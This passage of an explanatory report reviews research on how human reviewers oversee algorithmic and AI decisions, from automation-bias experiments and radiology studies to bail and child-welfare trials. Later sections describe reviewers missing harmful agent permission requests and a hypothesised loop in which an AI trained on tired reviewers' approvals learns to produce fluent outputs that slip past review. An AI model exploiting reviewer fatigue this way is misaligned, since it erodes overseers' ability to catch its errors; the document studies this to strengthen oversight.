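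An office does not know the remaining variance in advance, so Ye and colleagues developed a method that estimates it during the checks. In a simulation, the method matched the accuracy of an even spread with up to 22.7% fewer checks. In a real survey with 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%. A small office could probably spread its measurement checks evenly and lose little, unless its claim types differ greatly in importance, difficulty or cost.

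Checking claims near the threshold and checking claims at random take up the same staff time. Checks near the threshold prevent the most harm, but the office still needs some random checks to find irregular claims that the model scores as safe.

### A diet of hard cases

Selective automation also makes the reviewer's job harder, because the AI handles the easy cases. When Agarwal and colleagues left only the uncertain statements to people, participants were right about 64% of the time, compared with 73.5% when people judged all the statements. A manager comparing these figures might mistake the harder cases for a decline in staff performance.

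The same shift can make reviewers look responsible for most of the remaining errors. In the experiment, people were wrong on more than a third of the statements the AI left to them, but the AI would have done no better on them. An office that judges its officers by their error rate should compare that rate with the model's on the same claims. Otherwise, it risks turning the officers into the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

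Each participant judged only eight such statements under each policy, so the experiment doesn't show how doing this work for months would affect people. Difficult claims may tire officers and leave them with less patience for the last files of the day. Officers who rarely see an ordinary claim may forget what one looks like and start to treat common quirks, such as a misspelt employer's name, as suspicious. New officers may also miss out on the easy cases on which people usually learn a job.

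One remedy would be to mix some ordinary claims into each officer's queue. If officers review 200 difficult claims a month, adding 50 ordinary ones at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours. The office can draw these from its random checks, so that the same reviews also help measure the model's performance. It should also track officers' accuracy and time per claim over several months, and compare officers who get the mixed queue with those who see only difficult claims.

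## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Sending the right claims to officers for review achieves nothing if they approve whatever the system outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself. Officers may be swayed by seeing the system's answer, stop looking for evidence, lose concentration, run out of time or feel safer agreeing. Not checking is also sometimes the sensible choice.

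Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, as when an officer stops a legitimate payment on the system's advice. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks an altered payslip in an unflagged claim.

### Missed events and wrong commands

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka also describes it in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that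 the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. It did not announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives these results as 41% and 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. The instruments that contradicted the aid were on the same screen.

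The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop improving performance overall once it failed on about one event in five.

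The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little if they already believe it does.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

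### Anchoring on the answer shown

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how much a suggested answer affects radiologists by asking 27 of them to put 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that was supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

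| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists, especially the less experienced ones. The AI was also fictitious, as Sánchez notes, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. After a few weeks, radiologists would probably stop trusting a real system that was wrong in 30% of cases.

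In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI marks showing possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On some scans, the marks pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

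Experience helped in both studies but protected readers fully only in the second. Few readers in either study were very experienced, so the difference could be due to chance. The form of the advice may also matter, because an expert can see that a marked spot is harmless, while a category is already a complete answer. An office should not assume that seniority fully protects its reviewers from this error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the finding that experts also follow incorrect advice.

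Anchoring may be stronger when reviewers never have to state their own view. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi that predicts whether an inmate will reoffend, and its screen has one button to confirm the assessment and another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that this design encourages people to comply, and reports that users agree with the system 96.8% of the time. The agreement rate alone does not show that they are wrong to agree.

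### Looking for less evidence

An output can also lead a reviewer to stop looking for evidence. For example, a benefits officer who would have phoned the claimant reads "stop payment" and does not call, so they never get the evidence the call could have provided. This differs from anchoring, which affects how the officer weighs evidence they already have.

An officer who opens the payroll record may still look at the figures without taking them in, or notice a mismatch and explain it away. In both cases, the office's computer logs would show an opened record followed by an approval. The students in the flight experiment had all the information they needed on one screen, so difficulty accessing it cannot explain why they followed wrong instructions.

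### When not checking is reasonable

Accepting an output without checking it is often sensible when the source is usually right. As before, a check costs €15, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents an expected loss of more than that. If a wrong "pay" recommendation costs the benefits office €600 and a check reveals 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 3% of these recommendations are wrong (15 / (0.8 × 600)). If only 1% are wrong, an officer who accepts them unchecked saves the office money. The same error rate might justify checking every "stop payment" recommendation, because a family whose payments are wrongly stopped can lose its home.

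Accepting a wrong output is careless when the expected harm clearly outweighs the effort of checking, or when the contradicting evidence is already in view and takes only a glance to use. The students with the aid might have had an excuse if they had used the attention they saved to track the target better, but they tracked it no better than the students without it.

Accepting recommendations without checking them can be reasonable for the reviewer but bad for everyone else. Suppose an officer reviews flagged claims, half of which are irregular, and that passing an irregular claim is as bad as rejecting a valid one. Checking a claim always gives the right answer, but the officer dislikes doing it as much as a 15% chance of making a mistake. Without a recommendation, the officer would be wrong half the time by guessing, so they check every claim and make no mistakes. The office then adds a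 system whose recommendations are right 90% of the time. Following a recommendation unchecked carries a 10% chance of a mistake, which the officer prefers to checking. They stop checking, and 10 of every 100 decisions are now wrong, which harms the claimants and the office.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study when advice has this effect on a perfectly rational person. They assume that people can choose how thoroughly to check, and that removing more uncertainty takes more effort. They prove that advice then never makes decisions worse on average if there are only two possible states, such as "irregular" and "in order". The result is different in the invented example because its check takes the same effort however little remains to be learned, as a fixed twenty-minute procedure does.

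With three possible states, advice can make decisions worse even under those conditions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a patient who may be severely ill, be at low risk or have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Advice can leave the doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the decision. With four states, it can also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most. Where advice can do harm, decisions may get worse before they get better as the advice becomes more informative. An office that replaces a poor model with a mediocre one could therefore make worse decisions, even if its officers are rational.

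### Attention when errors are rare

It is hard to keep checking carefully for errors when they are rare. If an officer reviews 20 recommendations a day and 2% of them are wrong, the officer will see a wrong one about every two and a half days, and almost every check will confirm the recommendation.

The officer's experience can also be misleading. A system that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right, so 100 thorough checks without an error are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. But an officer who has approved 100 outputs and checked only ten knows much less. Even with an error rate of 5%, ten checks would find no errors about 60% of the time. The other 90 approvals may feel like successes because nobody has reported an error in them to the officer.

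The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment gave the radiologists a similar reason to trust the AI. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) notes that both inexperienced and experienced readers spent less time per mammogram as the experiment went on. Growing trust may have contributed, but people also get faster as they learn to use the software.

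### Too little time

If the benefits office has only 130 hours a month for the 650 flags from its lower threshold, officers get twelve minutes per claim instead of twenty and must leave something out. Skipping the phone call doesn't change what appears on the form, but a claim without a decision stays in the queue. Officers who run out of time therefore skip the call and accept the system's answer.

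Faster systems make reviewers more likely to accept wrong outputs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output can overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It also quotes the AI company Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it. Managers who see review as a bottleneck have a strong reason to shorten the review.

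### Safety in agreeing

Agreeing with the system can also be safer for the reviewer, as it probably was for the judges in Kentucky, who could then share the blame for a bad outcome with the state.

The flight experiment gives some support to the idea that people hand over responsibility. Students who said the aid allowed them to off-load responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions. They said this after the task, though, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

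If responsibility is the problem, adding a second reviewer may not help much. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals did. The members of each pair may have relied on each other, but the student acting as co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve.

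*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, distinguishes reading a breast image from planning the patient's care. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the trainees sometimes categorised the image correctly but still changed their plan for the patient to follow the estimate. This happened in 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. Trainees may have felt safer following the AI on a decision with consequences, or they may have known less about treatment than about reading images.

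A benefits officer might similarly write "payslip appears genuine" in the file and then stop the payment. An office that audited only the officer's notes on the evidence would conclude that the review was working.

### An AI that got worse during use

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, studied physicians using an AI as it became less reliable. According to Neely's commentary on the trial, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the AI's help while the researchers reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero.

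The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said that it had.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so a physician could answer correctly only by disagreeing with it. An accuracy of 58% means the physicians rejected its answer in more than half the cases. Yet most of them did not report that the system had deteriorated. They may have treated each disagreement as a difficult recording or doubted their own hearing. A reviewer can therefore overrule a broken system many times without reporting the problem, and the next reviewer will trust it as before.

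One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This is often proposed to prevent anchoring, but it did not improve their performance. In the final block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

If anchoring had been the main problem, judging first should have helped. But a physician who has already chosen an answer may still defer to the AI when it disagrees, if they are not sure of what they heard. The separate judging that Berger and colleagues tested avoids this because the person never sees the AI's answer. The trial had only 48 physicians, so part of the 13-point gap could be chance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that judging first is not a reliable remedy than that it does harm.

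The researchers also changed the task in the last block by mismatching the sounds and the visual display, so confusing recordings, rather than the AI's bad advice, may have caused some of the fall in accuracy. The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Neely adds that the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. That limits how far the results apply to ordinary work, but a slow decline would probably be even harder to notice.

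### Leaving the worst recommendations alone

Reviewers also need to pick the right outputs to change. In an online experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) had 292 people complete a prediction task using a recommendation from either an algorithm or another participant. Some participants had to hand over the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation.

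Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, which made the final decisions less accurate.

This may be because the algorithm did worst on cases where the participants had little idea of the answer themselves. In a summary of the study, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between greater use and lower accuracy probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how much the monitor knows and whether the monitor understands the information behind the recommendation. Benefits officers have payslips and can phone claimants, so they may do better. But the office cannot tell this from how many recommendations they change, because they might mostly be adjusting ones that were already nearly right.

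### Drafts

Many systems now write letters or code for a person to approve. A reviewer checking a score has to judge whether one number is plausible. But a letter explaining why a payment has stopped may contain twenty statements, each of which could be wrong, and may also omit the claimant's right to appeal. An officer can see at once whether the letter is well written, but has to open the claimant's file to check the facts.

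*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, published in 2026, covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all needed editing before being sent. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

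These results do not suggest that clinicians routinely sent drafts unread, but frequent editing does not show that they caught the important errors. A doctor can shorten a reply and make it warmer but leave a wrong dose in it. To find out whether review works, a clinic would have to count wrong statements before and after editing.

### Plans, code and proposed actions

Software agents are AI systems that plan a task and carry out its steps, for example by changing files or running programs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee such agents.

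The developers did much of this work before an agent started. They restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and most never actively looked at the reasoning it displayed. Afterwards they reviewed the results, but there was a lot of code and they understood it less well than code they had written. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size. If the agent fixed a mistake, the developer had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other code too.

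Many developers took shortcuts when reviewing a coding agent's work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others relied on automated tests, whose quality depends on the person or system that wrote them. Developers also skimmed summaries and results for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when they worked with an unfamiliar programming language or library. One released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Someone who does not know a language is unlikely to notice a subtle error in the code, even when reading every line.

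Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Agents that have learned from similar code may both misunderstand the same instruction.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody could follow everything an agent does. This is convincing for prototypes, where some developers let the agent run freely because little depended on the result, but less so for software that many people use. One developer working on such software still read and approved every line. The interviews cannot show how many errors either approach missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and longer ones are probably harder to review.

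Some agents ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests, and that 1,053 paid testers stopped only about 14% of the harmful requests placed among the ones they reviewed. They stopped fewer as sessions got longer, which fits the idea that attention fades. Most requests are harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but the testers' failure to stop most harmful requests is hard to explain otherwise. However, the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with its own automated check.

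### Whether reviewing erodes skill

The reviewers described so far had the skill to spot an error but didn't use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers also gradually lose that skill, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it fails.

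Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse, though they do not demonstrate it in a working system. Tired reviewers are more likely to approve confident, fluent outputs that are easy to skim, so training an AI system on their approvals may teach it to produce more outputs of that kind. Later reviewers would then find errors even harder to notice.

Their claim about skill is plausible, but much of the evidence they cite comes from people using AI to do a task rather than reviewing its work. One study they cite measured weaker brain connectivity while people wrote essays with AI. That may show that people were making less effort at the time, but it doesn't show that they had become worse writers. For the oversight of agents, they rely partly on developers' own accounts, including the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote.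 A direct test would follow reviewers for months, measure how many planted errors they caught, and compare them with people who kept doing the same work without AI.

The evidence about people who are still learning is more direct. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes a study of AI-assisted programming which found that using AI impaired people's conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly more efficient on average. A new benefits officer who has only approved recommendations may never learn what an altered payslip looks like. A refresher course designed for experienced staff would not be enough for this officer, who never had the skill in the first place.

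Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that people using a search engine have results to evaluate, while people using an agent have to authorise a series of actions as it works, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. This reply is stronger for a developer supervising an agent than for a benefits officer, who has a single recommendation to review, a file and time to read it.

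Reviewers are likely to lose the most skill where review was already superficial, because an officer who approves a stop after reading only the recommendation gets no practice at comparing the payslip with the payroll record. If these reviewers later try to review carefully, they may fail because they have lost the skill.

To stay skilled, people have to spend time on work that the system could do faster. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes recent economic models that treat this skill as an investment, in which a firm gives up some output now so that its workers can cope when the AI fails. If the benefits office's model rarely fails and claims can wait a few days, the office may reasonably invest less in this skill. But it should plan to pause decisions during a failure, since its officers may no longer be able to process 10,000 claims without the model.

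## What happens when reviewers overrule the model

In one large US city, judges rejected more than half of an algorithm's recommendations to detain a defendant. A high override rate shows that reviewers are not just approving everything, but overrides only help if the reviewers' decisions are better than the system's. A high rate doesn't establish that, because a reviewer who decided every case by coin toss would also overrule the system about half the time.

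### Information and noise

Suppose the benefits office's system recommends stopping a payment and the officer decides to pay. The officer may have phoned the employer and learned that the payroll record was out of date, which is information the model lacked. Or the officer may have been tired, liked the claimant's manner on the phone, or felt bad about a harsh decision the day before. None of this is evidence about the claim, and researchers call such influences noise. Prejudice isn't evidence either, but the errors it causes repeatedly affect the same people.

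*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a sign of noise in bail decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' decisions, and following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. A model like this learns a judge's habits but not how the judge departs from those habits in individual cases. If those departures had contained much useful information, removing them would have made the decisions worse.

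An officer may also accept the model's estimate but have another aim. For example, the officer may agree that a claim may be irregular but pay it because the family is about to lose its flat. The office's records would show the same override in all of these cases.

### Outcomes for only some people

Outcomes often do not show whether overruling the model was right either, because the office may know them only for the claims it paid. Suppose 100 claims have scores near 0.30 and the system recommends paying them all. An officer overrules it on 20 and stops those payments. Of the 80 claims paid, 16 (20%) later prove irregular.

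If the model is calibrated, about 30 of the 100 claims were irregular, so 14 of the 20 stopped claims must have been, and the officer is good at spotting irregular claims. But if the scores are too high and only 20 of the 100 were irregular, only four of the stopped claims were, and the officer did no better than picking at random. In both cases, 16 of the 80 paid claims were irregular, so the paid claims can't show which case is true.

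Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The office wants to find out whether the officer had useful information beyond the score, so it can't solve the problem by assuming that the stopped claims were irregular as often as paid claims with the same score. That would assume the officer had no such information.

### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Angelova and colleagues call either outcome misconduct.

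For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk score for a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges overruled 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. The report also included facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge, and warnings from a court officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, so it contained most of what they knew about the case.

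A judge might overrule the algorithm because they want to release more people than it recommends. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose an officer in the benefits office pays 60 of 100 flagged claims, and 15 of those 60 are irregular. If the officer had paid the 60 claims with the lowest scores instead, perhaps only ten would have been irregular. By choosing different claims from the model, the officer let through five more irregular ones without paying any more people. An officer who only thought the threshold was too strict would have paid the 60 lowest-scoring claims and matched the model's results.

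For bail, this comparison requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if judges had released them. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%.

For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line shows how often these defendants would commit misconduct if a judge released all of them, as the algorithm would with that score as its cut-off. The researchers repeated this for other cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range of judges' release rates.

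About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or the estimated social cost of each kind of misconduct. 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% figure in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

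They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. People released at random would have a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, the estimated average for all defendants, while the people judges actually released had a rate of 15.9%. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% from the comparison with the algorithm, with a standard error of 14 percentage points rather than six.

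Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would also lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, to 14.7%. But more defendants would commit misconduct in total. Judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants were released and went on to commit misconduct. If judges released everyone, about 15 would. A city might accept this increase to keep many more people out of jail.

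The method also works only if judges had no other legitimate aim. This is reasonable for bail in this city, where the law allowed only one. If a benefits office let its officers consider hardship, the same test would count lenient decisions made for that reason as mistakes.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so this was not just luck. To find out what distinguished these judges, Angelova and colleagues divided all the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups. The high-skill group consisted of judges whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably included some who did somewhat worse.

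The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. A court could not have used override rates alone to tell them apart. The groups also did not differ significantly in years of experience or in having a law degree, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained models to predict each group's decisions from the same facts the algorithm used. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, while high-skill judges did better than theirs, which suggests that the high-skill judges had good reasons when they departed from their usual pattern.

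Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact helps much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that does predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, without information about what defendants could afford. High-skill judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

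Judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone who had been released before trial and then arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The rate fell among low-skill judges but not among high-skill judges.

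Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about what they considered when setting money bail. Low-skill judges gave more weight to race, and high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The groups are small, so these differences are only suggestive, but they fit the pattern in the court records.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Managers who more often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, and most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

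### Leniency in Virginia

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing risk score to help judges find low-risk people they could divert from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response but also systematically departed from the recommendations. It found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

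Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the score recommended, and that Black defendants received longer ones. The influence of the recommendations also seems to have faded over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were becoming dependent on them.

These overrides are harder to assess than those in the bail study because sentencing has several aims. A judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves another chance even if people of that age reoffend more often. Records of later arrests cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what punishment is for. Longer sentences for Black defendants than for others with the same recommendation are harder to defend in this way, although the judges may have known things about the cases that the researchers did not.

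Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges correctly recognised some of the more dangerous defendants, it underestimates the increase in reoffending.

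### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial can avoid part of this problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from one such trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. The tool recommended either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which does not.

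Even with random assignment, nobody knows which of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. But the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble without cash bail should be the same in both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. With the tool, the judge gives signature bonds to 620 people who are not rearrested, and without it, to 600. The tool must then have spared about 20 people an unnecessary cash bail, however many defendants would have stayed out of trouble without it.

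In the real trial, the judge disagreed with the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright found a large effect on lenient bail decisions. Grimon and Mills, whose own trial appears below, note that an earlier analysis of the Dane County experiment covered only one judge, so the result may reflect that judge more than judges in general.

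Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done on its own. Because the tool never decided alone in the trial, they could calculate only a range of possible results. They still found that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who is later rearrested, the judge was the better choice. At lower ratios, they could not tell from the data which was better.

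This seems to contradict the study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than an algorithm. The two studies used different tools and courts, but they also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests who better distinguishes high-risk from low-risk defendants. The Dane County researchers tested the tool with its built-in cut-offs. A tool could rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still recommend cash bail too often because its cut-offs are too strict. If an office finds that its reviewers improve on a system's recommendations, it should therefore check whether changing the cut-offs would achieve the same improvement.

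### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the workers can consult hundreds of pieces of data about a family's past, as well as what the caller says. A risk score condenses the data into one number, and county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high.

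For a time, a fault caused the system to show some workers incorrect scores, and they were more likely to overrule these than correct ones. This is encouraging, given that most radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted wrong suggestions. The hotline workers were not told which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account and could look up much of the family's history themselves, so they could notice a score that made no sense.

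The fault was an unusually good test because it changed the score without changing anything about the family. But it shows only that workers treated wrong scores differently. It cannot show how much workers' discretion improved the accuracy of decisions overall, as Angelova and colleagues noted in a 2022 draft.

### Better decisions without following the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a later trial in Colorado that measured what happened to 4,681 children reported to one county's child-welfare agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted probability that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years.

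The score summarised the family's past contact with the agency but did not reflect the new allegation. Before the trial, workers practised with examples that showed why this mattered. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A high-scoring child should not be investigated if the allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

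The main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score, which is about a tenth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The combined result only just reached the usual standard for statistical significance, and the result for injuries fell slightly short. There was no detectable change in how many children were reported again.

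Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall than teams without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They did choose different families, so a manager who checked only how closely decisions followed the score would have missed the tool's effect. Children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate later had fewer harmful hospital visits than children whom the other teams decided not to investigate. Investigators visited neither group at that point, so the teams with the score had probably become better at recognising who was safe. When they did investigate, they found injuries on about 11% of children, compared with 6% for teams without the score.

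Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The meeting notes give some support to this. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and the difference between past and present events. The benefits were concentrated in cases that workers found uncertain or discussed for at least 15 minutes.

The effects on racial disparities are less certain. Workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children at similar risk, while workers with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. An earlier draft also reported a highly significant reduction in health gaps between groups, but Grimon and Mills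 traced the significance to a statistical software error. The gaps are still smaller in the corrected analysis, but the reduction is no longer statistically significant.

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the trial could not directly test whether workers improved on it. Grimon and Mills estimate that they did, and that workers protected Hispanic and low-income children from the extra investigations that following the score would have caused. The evidence that workers improved on the algorithm is weaker than the trial's evidence that the score helped workers.

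### What separates the settings

The Colorado workers had an obvious advantage over the bail judges because everyone knew that the score left out the most important fact in each case, the new allegation. Bail judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, but some were useful warnings and others meant little, and most judges did not separate the two well. Extra information is therefore not enough unless reviewers know which parts matter.

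Bail judges might learn from feedback, but they get little of it. When a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to a different judge. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the people they released went on to commit misconduct. Laboratory studies offer some support for this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people predicted reoffending much better in an experiment that told them immediately whether each answer was right than in experiments that did not. Courts cannot provide feedback that quickly, and they can never provide any for people they detain.

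Both groups had training on their tools. The bail judges learned how the scores worked, while the Colorado workers also practised recognising cases that the score should not decide. This practice may be more useful for someone who has to overrule a system, although neither study tested it separately.

Time probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the Colorado score helped most in long discussions. But teams spent longer on difficult cases, so case difficulty may explain the benefit. The Colorado workers also decided in groups, which could have helped them notice one another's mistakes. Grimon and Mills found larger improvements in equity in bigger teams, but they did not assign workers to teams at random.

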